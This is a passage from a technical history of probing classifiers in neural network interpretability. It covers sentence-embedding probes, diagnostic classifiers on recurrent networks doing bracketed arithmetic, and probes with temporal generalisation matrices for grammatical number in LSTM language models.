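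Their probe was nonlinear, with a hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) as wide as its input. ReLUs pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This matters because, under the assumptions above, any weighted sum of the entries of $s$ has an expected value of zero whatever the sentence length, so a linear probe would learn very little about length. A hidden layer can compute the absolute value of each entry as $\text{ReLU}(s_i) + \text{ReLU}(-s_i)$ and add the results to estimate the size of the vector. The average therefore contains information about length, but the probe has to do some computation to extract it.

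In the word-order task, when the experimenters removed the sentence vector and left only the two word vectors, the score for the averages fell by only about three points. The classifier had mostly learned which English words tend to come before which others. The same change caused a large drop for the LSTM, so most of its advantage came from the sentence vector. Removing the sentence vector is an early and simple control for a probe that learns the task itself.

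A linear probe could not have done the word-order task properly, because it cannot use the sentence vector $s$ to choose between the two orders. Given the three vectors side by side, it computes $a \cdot s + b \cdot w_1 + c \cdot w_2 + d$. Swapping the two words changes this score by $(b - c) \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$, which doesn't involve $s$. Adi and colleagues tried several architectures with one to three layers and kept the one that performed best. They did not give this limitation of linear probes as their reason for using a hidden layer.

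They also shuffled the words of each sentence before encoding it. The LSTM auto-encoder's scores barely changed, so its success on word order came from a general ability to store sequences rather than from the regularities of English. Scores fell further for skip-thought vectors, which come from a GRU trained to predict the neighbouring sentences. Their accuracy on length dropped from 82.1% to 68.2%, which suggests that this encoder relied on the usual order of English words.

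### Syntax in translation encoders

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether a network that learns to translate from pairs of plain sentences also learns the syntax of the source language. One property they tested was voice, meaning whether the English sentence was active or passive. They used logistic regression, a linear probe, which reached about 93% accuracy on an LSTM encoder trained to translate English into French, compared with about 83% for always answering "active".

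On an encoder trained to reproduce the English sentence, the classifier did no better than always answering "active". Yet a decoder can reproduce a passive sentence only if the vector preserves the fact that it is passive. The comparison suggests that both encoders stored voice, but only the one trained to translate stored it in a form that a linear classifier could read.

An average score can hide large differences between sentences. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compared recurrent translation encoders with a parser based on a probabilistic grammar. The parser was less accurate overall but often did well on sentences where the encoders did badly.

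### Following information through the layers

Fitting the same kind of probe to each recurrent layer of a network can show where a property is easiest to decode. *From phonemes to images* (Gelderloos and Chrupała, 2016) did this with a model of how children might learn language. The model had three GRU layers of 1,024 units and learned to predict the visual features of an image from its caption. The captions were transcribed as phonemes with no spaces between words, and the model did not use recorded speech.

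A logistic regression predicted from the hidden state at each phoneme whether a word ended there. Its accuracy was 88% on the bottom layer, 86% on the middle one and 82% on the top one, compared with 71% for always predicting no. Other measures increased from the bottom layer to the top, including the correlation between the network's similarity scores for pairs of words and human ratings of their similarity in meaning, which rose from 0.09 to 0.28. Gelderloos and Chrupała concluded that lower layers are more sensitive to form and higher ones to meaning.

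The boundary scores don't show that the network had learned to find words. The experimenters fitted the same kind of classifier directly to the last few phonemes, and it scored 87% with two phonemes and 95% with four. The bottom layer was therefore about as informative as a record of the last two phonemes, which any recurrent network that remembers its recent input could provide.

Alain and Bengio applied their "thermometers" to image networks, usually training the probes to predict the same classes as the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point they measured. A linear probe suited this purpose because the network's final layer is also a linear classifier, so the probe shows how close an earlier layer's output is to what the final layer needs. Alain and Bengio considered probes with several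 layers "premature", partly because fitting them would no longer be a convex problem.

They also wanted a tool for finding faults. They built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half, and it trained successfully. The probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half, which the falling training error had not revealed. They suggested trying the method on recurrent networks too.

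Their error fell with depth, which makes sense because the last layer of an image classifier has to make the classes linearly separable. Gelderloos and Chrupała's word-boundary scores got worse with depth, plausibly because the GRU model only had to predict an image and could do so without preserving word boundaries in its top layer.

In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) compared the layers of four types of LSTM network, trained respectively for parsing, semantic role labelling (finding who did what to whom), translation and language modelling. A probe with a hidden layer of 300 ReLU units took each word's vector and predicted the word's part of speech and the labels of the phrases one, two and three levels above it in the parse tree. In "the keys to the old cabinet", the phrase one level above "cabinet" is the noun phrase "the old cabinet",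 and the phrase two levels above is the prepositional phrase "to the old cabinet".

For the language model, which was trained without parse trees, accuracy on the highest of these labels rose from 42% for the input vectors to 64% at the second layer. Guessing each word's most frequent label gave 45%. The parser was trained on explicit syntactic labels, but accuracy at its second layer was only slightly higher, at 67%.

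Blevins and colleagues also reported that the higher a label was in the tree, the deeper the layer that predicted it best. Their figures support this for three of the networks. In the translation encoder, for example, part of speech was easiest to predict from layer 1 and the highest phrase labels from layer 4. But in the language model, all four properties were easiest to predict from layer 2, although the network did learn information useful for predicting phrase labels.

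It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learned syntax. The networks read the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector contained information about its neighbours, which helps a classifier guess a phrase label. Blevins and colleagues tried adding the average of the neighbouring word vectors to the word's own vector, and this did worse than guessing each word's most frequent label. But averaging loses word order, which even an untrained recurrent network partly preserves, and they did not test an untrained network.

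### A sparse classifier and the sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used a classifier to find a single interpretable cell. They were testing whether a language model trained without labels could provide good features for classifying the sentiment of reviews, not trying to explain a network. They trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM for a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews.

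They ran labelled reviews through the trained network and fitted a logistic regression to the final cell states, with what is known as an L1 penalty. If $L(w)$ is the classifier's error on the training examples, the fit minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The L1 penalty has the same slope however small a weight becomes, so a feature that helps only slightly gets a weight of exactly zero. The more common squared penalty flattens near zero and leaves many small weights. With very few labelled examples, the L1 penalty worked better, which suggested that most of the features were irrelevant. Radford and colleagues then looked at how much each feature contributed and found that a single unit dominated.

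A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit's final values formed two clear groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. The researchers also coloured the text by the unit's value, as Karpathy and colleagues had done, to show how the estimate changed over the course of a review.

Radford and colleagues inferred that almost all the network's information about sentiment lay in this one number. The two scores don't establish that, because adding the other units to the classifier would hardly improve it even if they carried copies of the same information. Radford and colleagues could have tested the claim by fitting a classifier to the remaining 4,095 units, but they reported no such result.

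They tested whether the unit affected the output by fixing its value while the network generated text. Holding it at 1 produced reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and holding it at −1 produced complaints about broken products, so the network did use the information. However, the paper printed only a handful of samples and did not measure how often the change worked. Some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

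It is uncertain why a single unit would carry so much information. Radford and colleagues suggested that the LSTM's gates might encourage it, and the update equation shows how. The forget gate multiplies each cell by its own factor, so a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i c_i$ becomes $\sum_i w_i f_i c_i$ at the next step. A quantity spread over many cells keeps its proportions only if their forget gates all have the same value, whereas a quantity stored in one cell needs only that cell's gate to stay open. This would make single cells convenient for long-term memory, though it could also be stored across several cells.

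### Several origins and several aims

Judging by their reference lists, the papers that introduced these classifiers do not seem to share a single origin. Three of them appeared between August and October 2016. Adi and colleagues cited Elman and Karpathy. Gelderloos and Chrupała also cited both, but cited Elman's 1990 paper only for the difficulty of training simple recurrent networks. Neither paper cited the other, Shi and colleagues, or Alain and Bengio. Alain and Bengio cited none of the language studies, even in a revised version with references from 2017. The closest forerunner they named was 2011 work by Montavon, Braun and Müller, who used a non-linear form of PCA to reduce each layer of an image network to a few principal components, then fitted a linear classifier to them.

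Radford and colleagues took their procedure from the 2015 paper on skip-thought vectors, which used logistic regression to evaluate the vectors as features. Blevins and colleagues said their method followed Shi and colleagues and two 2017 papers on translation led by Yonatan Belinkov. Their paper did not cite Alain and Bengio or the Adi study, which Belinkov had also worked on.

*Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) credits Alain and Bengio with originally proposing the concept of probes. This is fair for the name and for the layer-by-layer use in image networks, but it can make the history look simpler than it was. The speech researchers drew on different earlier work. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017) cites both Elman's 1991 paper and Gelderloos and Chrupała.

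The groups also used classifiers for different purposes, which affects how much a hidden layer matters. Adi and colleagues ranked encoders. A probe that does some of the computation itself can still rank encoders fairly if it does the same amount for each, but their probe's hidden layer grew with the vector, so larger encoders also got larger probes. Blevins and colleagues compared layers, using a probe of fixed size within each network. Their ranking holds for that probe, but a linear probe might favour a later layer if the network first stores a property in a form like XOR and makes it linearly readable only in that later layer.

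The requirement is stricter when the aim is to test what a network computes. In the Amsterdam group's study of arithmetic, the classifier tested whether a network kept track of a particular intermediate result, so the classifier had to avoid calculating that result itself.

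## 2016 to 2018: the arithmetic experiments that named diagnostic classifiers

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, asked how a recurrent network works out the value of an expression like ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ) when it reads one symbol at a time. They presented the paper at a workshop in Barcelona in December 2016, and Hupkes and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2018. Arithmetic suited the question because it has explicit procedures. For any such procedure, the researchers could specify which number a network following it should hold after each symbol, and then train a probe to look for that number.

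### Bracketed sums as a language

The language comes from Veldhoen's 2015 master's thesis. Its 25 words are the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and the two brackets. Every operation gets its own pair of brackets, so each expression has only one reading. The meaning of an expression is its value. The brackets matter because of subtraction, since ( 8 − ( 5 − 7 ) ) is 10 but ( ( 8 − 5 ) − 7 ) is −4. An expression with nine numbers has eight operators and eight pairs of brackets, which makes 33 words.

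Each network processed a whole expression, and a linear output layer then predicted the expression's value from the last hidden state. The only training signal was the squared error of that prediction. The networks received no intermediate results, and they received brackets only as words in the input.

The training set had 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths: one, two, four, five and seven numbers. Only 21 different expressions contain one number and 882 contain two, so the training set contained many repeats of these. The researchers left out lengths three, six, eight and nine to test whether the networks could handle new structures as well as new numbers.

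Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 SRNs and 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units and two-dimensional word vectors. Three SRNs had high errors even on expressions with three numbers, and it was unclear how much the other 17 had learned about the brackets. In a short summary published later in 2018, Hupkes and colleagues concluded more bluntly that SRNs cannot find a solution that generalises. Most of the GRUs did generalise, and their error rose slowly with expression length, including at lengths missing from the training set.

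The GRUs performed much worse on right-branching expressions, such as ( 3 + ( 4 − ( 5 + 1 ) ) ), than on left-branching ones, such as ( ( ( 3 + 4 ) − 5 ) + 1 ). In a right-branching expression, each new bracket opens inside the right half of the last. The analysis that follows concerns the best of the 20 GRUs.

### A tree network that plots could explain

The Amsterdam group also trained a network that receives the bracket structure from outside. This tree network, or recursive neural network, combines the vectors for the left part, the operator and the right part of a bracket into one new vector:

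$$p = \tanh(W_L x_1 + W_M x_2 + W_R x_3 + b)$$

The result $p$ then becomes part of the next larger bracket. The network learned by predicting whether the left expression in a pair was smaller than, equal to or larger than the right one. Six of the eight networks that Hupkes and colleagues trained got 98% to 99% of comparisons right, and the other two stayed at chance.

The vectors had only two entries, so the researchers could draw every step. The matrices $W_L$ and $W_R$ moved the left and right numbers onto two almost perpendicular lines. The operator then pushed the total towards one of two edges of a square, one for plus and one for minus, and tanh brought the coordinate that had gone too far back inside the square. When the result became part of a larger expression, the same matrices moved it onto the same two lines as the single numbers, so the network could repeat the step at every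 level.

These plots explained the tree network almost completely, and the researchers didn't need a probe. But the network's architecture already determined which parts to combine and in what order, so they only had to find out how it combined them. For the GRU, they also had to find out what it computed at each word.

### Two procedures for the same sum

One of the two procedures they considered, the recursive one, works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the value so far and the pending operator, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and uses the operator to combine the stored value with the bracket's value.

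The cumulative procedure, which the 2016 paper calls "incremental", adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It keeps a running total and a mode, which is either "add" or "subtract". A minus flips the mode and a plus leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores the current mode, and a closing bracket restores the most recently stored mode.

The table shows the values in both procedures after each symbol of ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ).

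| Symbol | Recursive: value of current bracket | Recursive: values set aside | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | add |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | add |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | subtract |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | subtract |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | add |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | add |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
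| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | subtract |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | subtract |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | add |

After the 3, the recursive value is 2 − 3 = −1 and the cumulative total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The 3 counts as positive because two minus signs apply to it. The 7 counts as negative, despite the plus before it, because the bracket containing it follows a minus. Both procedures end at −1.

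(The 2016 listing of the recursive procedure omits a step that resets the operator to plus at each opening bracket, and taken literally it gives −7 for this example. The table follows the corrected listing that Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, gives.)

The cumulative procedure amounts to removing the brackets. If $k_i$ is the number of minus signs that apply to the number $n_i$, the value of the expression is

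$$\sum_i (-1)^{k_i}\, n_i$$

which here is 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. The two procedures make different demands on memory. While it works on the inner brackets, the recursive procedure has to remember the 5 separately. The cumulative procedure has already merged the 5 into the total and only has to remember the modes.

### The case against plotting cells

Before they turned to probes, Hupkes and colleagues plotted the activations of individual GRU units, as Karpathy and colleagues had done for cells. They coloured the activations of all 15 units for three expressions and printed the cumulative mode alongside. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply when the mode switched from add to subtract, but unit 12 had hardly any weight in the output layer. Unit 10 might have been tracking whether a minus still applied. They also measured how often each gate was almost fully open or closed. Some units acted mainly as memory,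 but the gate measurements did not show what those units stored.

Hupkes and colleagues thought such plots could suggest hypotheses but not show whether they were right. Their 2018 paper compares studying the plots to "searching for a needle in a haystack". Nobody can inspect the cells over thousands of examples, so the conclusions remain qualitative and cover only a small part of what the network does. The plots also miss information spread over several units and are hard to read when one unit has several functions.

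These are objections to plots of single cells and gates. The 2018 paper cites Elman for the SRN architecture but does not discuss his principal components or argue that probes should replace PCA. Its objection about distributed information does not apply to PCA, which Elman adopted partly to capture distinctions spread over many units. One of the visualisation studies listed by the Amsterdam group also plotted whole state vectors, using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane.

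The complaint about qualitative conclusions does apply to Elman's plots. A 15-unit network has 105 pairs of principal components, few enough to plot them all with the points coloured by mode, but neither paper reports trying this. Hupkes mentions in the background chapter of the 2020 thesis that earlier studies of artificial grammars often analysed trajectories through the state space, and lists Elman's 1991 paper as an example.

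### Turning a procedure into a probe

A diagnostic classifier starts from a column of the table. The GRU passes through 13 hidden states while it reads the example, and each procedure assigns a number to each of them. The researchers collected such pairs from many expressions and fitted a linear probe to them. For a target $r_t$ such as the running total, this means choosing $w$ and $d$ to make

$$\sum_t \left(w \cdot h_t + d - r_t\right)^2$$

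small. The same $w$ and $d$ have to work at every position in every expression. A good fit therefore requires the network to keep the running total in the same form from beginning to end.

The Amsterdam group trained its probe to predict the intermediate state of an algorithm, whereas most of the probes that other groups were developing at the time predicted properties of the input, such as sentence length or voice. Wiles and Bloesch had also used an automaton's states as labels, but only to draw plots. The Amsterdam group measured how well the probe predicted its targets.

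The group trained three probes: one for the recursive value, one for the cumulative total and one for the cumulative mode. Each had only 15 weights and a constant, and a single nine-number expression provides 33 states to fit, so these probes were much less able to fit accidental patterns than Bullinaria's discriminants in 300 dimensions.

### A good fit to the running total

The probes predicted the cumulative total much better than the recursive value. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predictions and targets was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive value. The probe for the mode was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

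The mode scores need a baseline, because "add" is the more common answer. In a two-number expression, the mode is "subtract" only if the operator is a minus, and then after just two of the five symbols. If plus and minus are equally common, a probe that always output "add" would score 80%. That score falls for longer expressions but stays above half, because the first number is always added and later ones are equally likely to be added or subtracted. The 93% at nine numbers is therefore more impressive than the near-perfect scores on the shortest expressions.

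Hupkes and colleagues also plotted the probes' predictions symbol by symbol for two randomly chosen expressions. The cumulative prediction followed its target fairly closely, but it changed a little at every symbol, whereas the true running total changes only when a number arrives. They concluded that the GRU's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one but integrates information more gradually. In the 2016 paper, errors were also relatively high on some of the shortest expressions, another sign that the match was imperfect.

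These graphs resemble Elman's plot of component 2 against word position, but the Amsterdam group first chose what the direction should represent and then fitted it. They could therefore report how far the curve departed from their hypothesis.

### Why right-branching expressions fit badly

The 2016 and 2018 papers disagree most about right-branching expressions. The cumulative probes did very well on left-branching expressions with nine numbers and badly on right-branching ones. The 2016 paper treats this result as expected, reasoning that right-branching expressions require storing more modes on the stack and are harder to process locally. The 2018 paper calls the same result inconsistent with the cumulative strategy.

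The 2018 reading is right about the procedure as written. In a right-branching expression, all the closing brackets come after the last number. The procedure stores modes as the brackets open, but when it retrieves them there is nothing left to add or subtract. In a left-branching expression, brackets close between numbers, so the procedure has to restore a mode each time. If the stack were the source of difficulty, left-branching expressions should be harder.

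Right-branching expressions might be hard for a simpler reason. In a left-branching expression, each number takes the sign directly in front of it, so a network could ignore the brackets. In a right-branching one, a number's sign depends on whether the count of minuses before it is odd or even. The network has to update this parity at every minus, and a single mistake gives the wrong sign to every number until the next mistake. This would explain why the GRU's answers were poor on these expressions. It would also explain much of the probe's failure, since the cumulative target at the last symbol is the correct answer, which the network often had not computed.

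The misfit also weakens the comparison between the two hypotheses. In left-branching expressions, all the brackets open before the first number, so the recursive procedure sets aside only zeros and its value equals the running total at every symbol. An excellent fit on these expressions supports both procedures equally. The two differ a great deal on right-branching expressions, where the recursive value returns to zero at every bracket, but the cumulative probe did badly on those. The evidence for the cumulative procedure therefore comes mainly from expressions with mixed branching, which make up most random samples. In the worked example, the two sequences of targets are almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

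In the 2020 thesis, Hupkes refined this account by suggesting that the network might store a mode only when a minus is involved. It would then need almost no stack for left-branching expressions. To test this, Hupkes trained probes to predict whether at least one minus currently applied, and how many brackets had to close before none did. Both kinds of probe were highly accurate for almost all the GRUs and for a new set of LSTMs. Hupkes concluded that the networks had learned a shortcut for the cumulative strategy.

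The probe for "at least one minus applies" gave large weights to several units, which suggested a distributed code. But when Hupkes set all the probe's weights except one to zero, a single unit was enough for almost perfect accuracy, in both the best GRU and the best LSTM. A plot of that unit could have revealed the feature, which complicates the case against cell plots. The probe's weights were also a poor guide to where the information was, because they were spread over units that weren't needed for accurate predictions.

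### A linear probe can add

According to the 2018 paper, accurate predictions indicate that the hypothesised information is "indeed computed by the network". When that information is a running total, a linear probe is a weaker precaution than it looks, because the probe itself computes a weighted sum.

Suppose a network followed a version of the recursive procedure that stored each open bracket's value in its own hidden unit, with the sign the value would eventually take. After the 3 in the worked example, the outermost bracket's unit holds 5 and the middle bracket's unit holds 0. The innermost bracket is worth −1, but its unit holds +1 because the bracket will be subtracted. A probe that gives each unit a weight of 1 would output 6, the correct cumulative total, even though the network never computed that total. To output the recursive value, a probe would have to pick out the innermost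 open bracket and undo any change of sign, which it can't do with one fixed set of weights.

This network would produce the study's main result, a high score for the cumulative total and a low one for the recursive value, while still computing each bracket separately. A probe for the value set aside could distinguish it from a network that keeps only a running total, because after the 3 only the imaginary network still has the 5, stored in a separate unit. The Amsterdam group did not train such a probe.

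A plain running total is still the more likely explanation, because it takes less memory and nothing in the training rewarded a network for keeping the brackets apart. The probe for the mode provides further evidence, to which this objection doesn't apply. The mode is "add" when two minus signs apply to a number and "subtract" when only one does. This is XOR, which a linear probe can't compute from a record of the two signs. The probe's 93% accuracy across long expressions therefore suggests that the GRU had mostly combined the signs itself.

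Hupkes argues in the thesis that comparing hypotheses, instead of relying on one probe's accuracy, helps with the worry that the probe computes the answer itself. Comparison helps if the probe is equally suited to both hypotheses. But here a linear probe could assemble the running total from separate parts and could not do the same for the recursive value, so the comparison favoured the cumulative hypothesis.

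The test also compared only two procedures. The correlations of 0.95 and 0.52 show which one fits better, but a third might fit better still. The researchers themselves suggested two other possibilities, gradual integration and the minus-only stack. Hupkes acknowledges in the thesis that the method can only test hypotheses the researcher has already thought of.

The correlation of 0.52 is also hard to interpret. The group took it as evidence against the recursive strategy. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) found a correlation of about 0.31 between the vectors that transformers formed for operators and the values of the corresponding sub-expressions, and took it as evidence that the models represented those values. The two studies measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a fixed benchmark would have helped in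 the Amsterdam case, such as a measure of how well a linear probe predicts the recursive value from a network built to follow the cumulative procedure exactly.

### The effect of the output layer

The GRU was trained to produce the final answer through a linear output layer, so by the last symbol the answer had to be available as a weighted sum of the hidden units. The easiest way to achieve this may be to add each number along the output layer's direction as it arrives. A network that did this would have a running total that a linear model could read at every step.

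This doesn't make the result false, since such a network would really be keeping a running total. But it does mean that the output layer helped determine the form of the information, so the success of a linear probe here is weak evidence about networks with other outputs. Hupkes and colleagues cite the direct connection between hidden layer and output as a reason to expect linear probes to work. That reason applies to the answer itself but not to values that a recursive network would store for later, because the output layer never has to read them while they are stored.

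Neither paper reports applying the network's own output layer to the intermediate states. If that layer gave 6 after the 3 in the worked example, the running total would lie in the direction the network uses for its answers, and finding it would not require a fitted probe.

In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) trained an LSTM on a similar language with the digits 0 to 9, in which sums and differences wrap around at 10. They placed a network with a hidden layer of 256 units between the last hidden state and the answer, so the LSTM didn't have to encode the answer linearly. A linear regression on the last hidden state still predicted the answer with a correlation of 0.97. The final value can therefore be linearly readable without a linear output layer. They didn't probe intermediate states to test whether the running total is also linearly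 readable.

### What an untrained network would have shown

Neither of the Amsterdam papers compares the trained GRU with one whose weights are random. Some success would be possible without learning anything about signs. If plus and minus are equally common, every number after the first is as likely to be added as subtracted, so a readout that ignored the operators could make use only of the first number. After $m$ numbers, the correlation between that first number and the running total is

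$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

or 0.71 after two numbers and 0.33 after nine. A network that merely remembered its first input would look quite good on short expressions. It would fall far short of 0.95 on long ones, although an untrained GRU might do somewhat better than this by mixing each number with the operator just before it.

Chrupała and Alishahi included an untrained network in their study for comparison. Training raised the correlation for the expression's value from 0.01 to 0.97. For the depth of the expression's tree, the untrained LSTM already reached 0.80, and training it to compute values reduced this to 0.70.

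The value result makes it unlikely that the Amsterdam group's main finding was an artefact of random weights, though values that wrap around at 10 are harder to guess from single digits than values in plain arithmetic. The depth result is more of a concern for Hupkes's later probes, because the number of brackets that must close before no minus applies is closely related to depth. An untrained network might therefore predict that number fairly well too.

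### The warning about gates

Hupkes and colleagues saw a danger in extending the method from the hidden state to the gates. A gate affects the network only after a multiplication and a non-linear function, so there is less reason to expect its information to be linearly readable. They warned that a non-linear probe, though it seems the natural choice, might infer features that the network doesn't use.

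They attributed this to the network projecting very small word vectors into a larger space. Each word in their study had two numbers, and the GRU combined these with the previous state to produce 15 values for each gate. This gives a flexible probe many combinations of the same input, some of which may happen to separate the labels. The probe could then find a feature that was present only in the sense that it can be worked out from the words.

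In the thesis, Hupkes trained probes on the gates of the best GRU. The probes predicted whether a minus applied and how many brackets had to close much better than they predicted the mode, and they predicted the running total very poorly. This makes sense if gates control what the hidden units keep and do not store the total themselves. No single gate was enough to predict whether a minus applied, although a single hidden unit was. The update gate gave better scores than the reset gate on every feature, but Hupkes left the reason open.

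Hupkes and colleagues argued that diagnostic classification, unlike most visualisation, would scale up to large networks trained on real language. They had tested it only on 15 units and a language with 25 words, and they proposed trying it next on language modelling, translation and semantic role labelling. Nobody can write out the correct intermediate values for those tasks, as the table above does for arithmetic, so researchers had to find a sentence property that a network must carry from word to word and that they could label reliably.

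## 2018 to 2019: tracking grammatical number in LSTM language models

Grammatical number is such a property. A network that predicts the next word has to keep track of the subject's number until it reaches the verb, as Elman's did in an artificial language, and the verb's form supplies the label. According to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), much of the early work on syntax in modern networks focused on subject-verb agreement.

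The hard cases are sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. Psycholinguists call "cabinet" an agreement attractor, meaning a noun between the subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. The term is unrelated to the attractors of dynamical systems. A network that matched the verb to the last noun before it would get most sentences right but fail whenever that noun was an attractor.

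Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested subject-verb agreement with about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia. An LSTM with 50 hidden units, trained to predict the verb's number, made errors on 0.83% of them. Even with four attractors between the subject and the verb, its error rate was 17.6%. But a language model of the same size, trained only to predict the next word, did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction does not provide enough signal to learn agreement.

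In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) got much better results from a carefully tuned LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trained on Wikipedia. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. To keep the model from relying on meaning, they made nonsense versions of each test sentence by swapping its content words for random ones with the same grammatical features. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

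In English, the LSTMs predicted the right form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. An LSTM limited to five words at a time scored 70.2% and 58.2%. In Italian, the full LSTMs reached 92.1% on original sentences, close to the 94.5% of human volunteers. The English set had only 41 original sentences, with nine nonsense variants of each, and some sentences were ambiguous. Gulordava and colleagues released their English model, and other groups then examined its internals to find where it represented grammatical number.

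### Ten probes on one language model

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied the Amsterdam group's diagnostic classifiers to this model. They ran the model on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word they recorded the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates of each layer, and trained a separate linear probe on each of these ten vectors. The label at every word was the number of the main verb.

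They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the model preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. These are the average accuracies:

| | Hidden state | Cell state | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, right verb | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| First layer, wrong verb | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
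| Second layer, right verb | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Second layer, wrong verb | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Number was easiest to decode from the second layer, and slightly easier from the cell state than from the hidden state. Giulianelli and colleagues compared the scores with a baseline of 50%, which may be too low for judging the weaker ones. About 68% of the subjects in the Wikipedia corpus are singular, and they do not mention balancing the two classes, so a probe that always answered "singular" might have matched the score of 0.65.

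Part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.65 follows from how the researchers sorted the sentences, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the probe reads what the model uses. The model chooses between "suggests" and "suggest" by comparing two weighted sums of the second layer's hidden state just before the verb. If the comparison favours the wrong form, a linear probe that reads number along a similar direction must be wrong too. This doesn't apply to earlier words, where the probes were more informative.

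### A separate probe for each word

If a single probe's accuracy drops mid-sentence, the network may no longer encode grammatical number, or it may encode it in a different form. To distinguish these possibilities, Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience, the temporal generalisation matrix, which Jean-Rémi King and Stanislas Dehaene described in 2014.

The method fits one probe, with weights $w_s$ and constant $d_s$, to the states at each time step $s$. It then tests every probe at every step $t$:

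$$A_{s,t} = \text{accuracy of the rule } w_s \cdot c_t + d_s > 0 \text{ at step } t$$

The diagonal of the matrix, where $s = t$, shows whether number can be decoded at each step. The other entries show whether the same code works at two different steps. As *From Thought to Action* (2025) explains for brain recordings, a stable code produces a square of high scores, while a changing code produces high scores only along the diagonal.

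Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6, and trained a probe at each step on the cell state of the second layer. In sentences that the model got right, the probes were accurate at the steps they were trained on. The probes for steps 1 to 5 also worked well at one another's steps, with the step 4 probe transferring best, but those for the subject and the verb transferred poorly. The researchers concluded that the network has a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a more stable "deep" code afterwards.

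A probe's accuracy at other time steps matters more here than its accuracy at the step it was trained on, because every training sentence had an attractor at the same position. From step 3 on, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the number of the latest noun and predicting the opposite. Such a probe would fail at steps 1 and 2, where the latest noun is the subject itself. The step-4 probe did well across steps, so it must have relied mostly on other information.

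Poor transfer from the subject is harder to interpret. Suppose one unit holds the subject's number until the verb, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and ten other units always take the number of the latest noun. At the subject, all eleven agree, and a probe with the usual penalty on large weights will weight them equally. If the subject is plural and a singular attractor follows, the ten units flip and the probe's sum becomes 1 − 10 = −9, so it classifies the subject as singular. The matrix would suggest that the code had changed, even though one unit held the subject's number throughout.

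On the sentences that the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues wrote that the states no longer contained information about the subject's number. But a two-way probe that is reliably wrong is still informative, because its answers can be reversed. Below-chance accuracy suggests that the state now looked like that of a sentence whose subject had the attractor's number.

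In these sentences, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. The researchers inferred that many errors begin with a faulty encoding of the subject and tried to repair that encoding.

### Correcting the state at the subject

For the repair, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the LSTM after it had read the subject and used the probes to adjust its activations. Suppose a logistic probe gives "plural" a probability $p$, and let $y$ be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The gradient of the probe's usual error with respect to the state $h$ is $(p - y)\,w$, so a step against the gradient changes the state to

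$$h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

The shift always runs along the probe's weight vector $w$ and is longer when the probe is further from the correct answer. The researchers set the step size $\eta$ to 0.5, so for a plural subject, a state with $p = 0.3$ would move by $0.35\,w$ and one with $p = 0.95$ by only $0.025\,w$. They shifted the hidden state and the cell state in both layers, each with its own probe, and then let the network read the rest of the sentence as usual.

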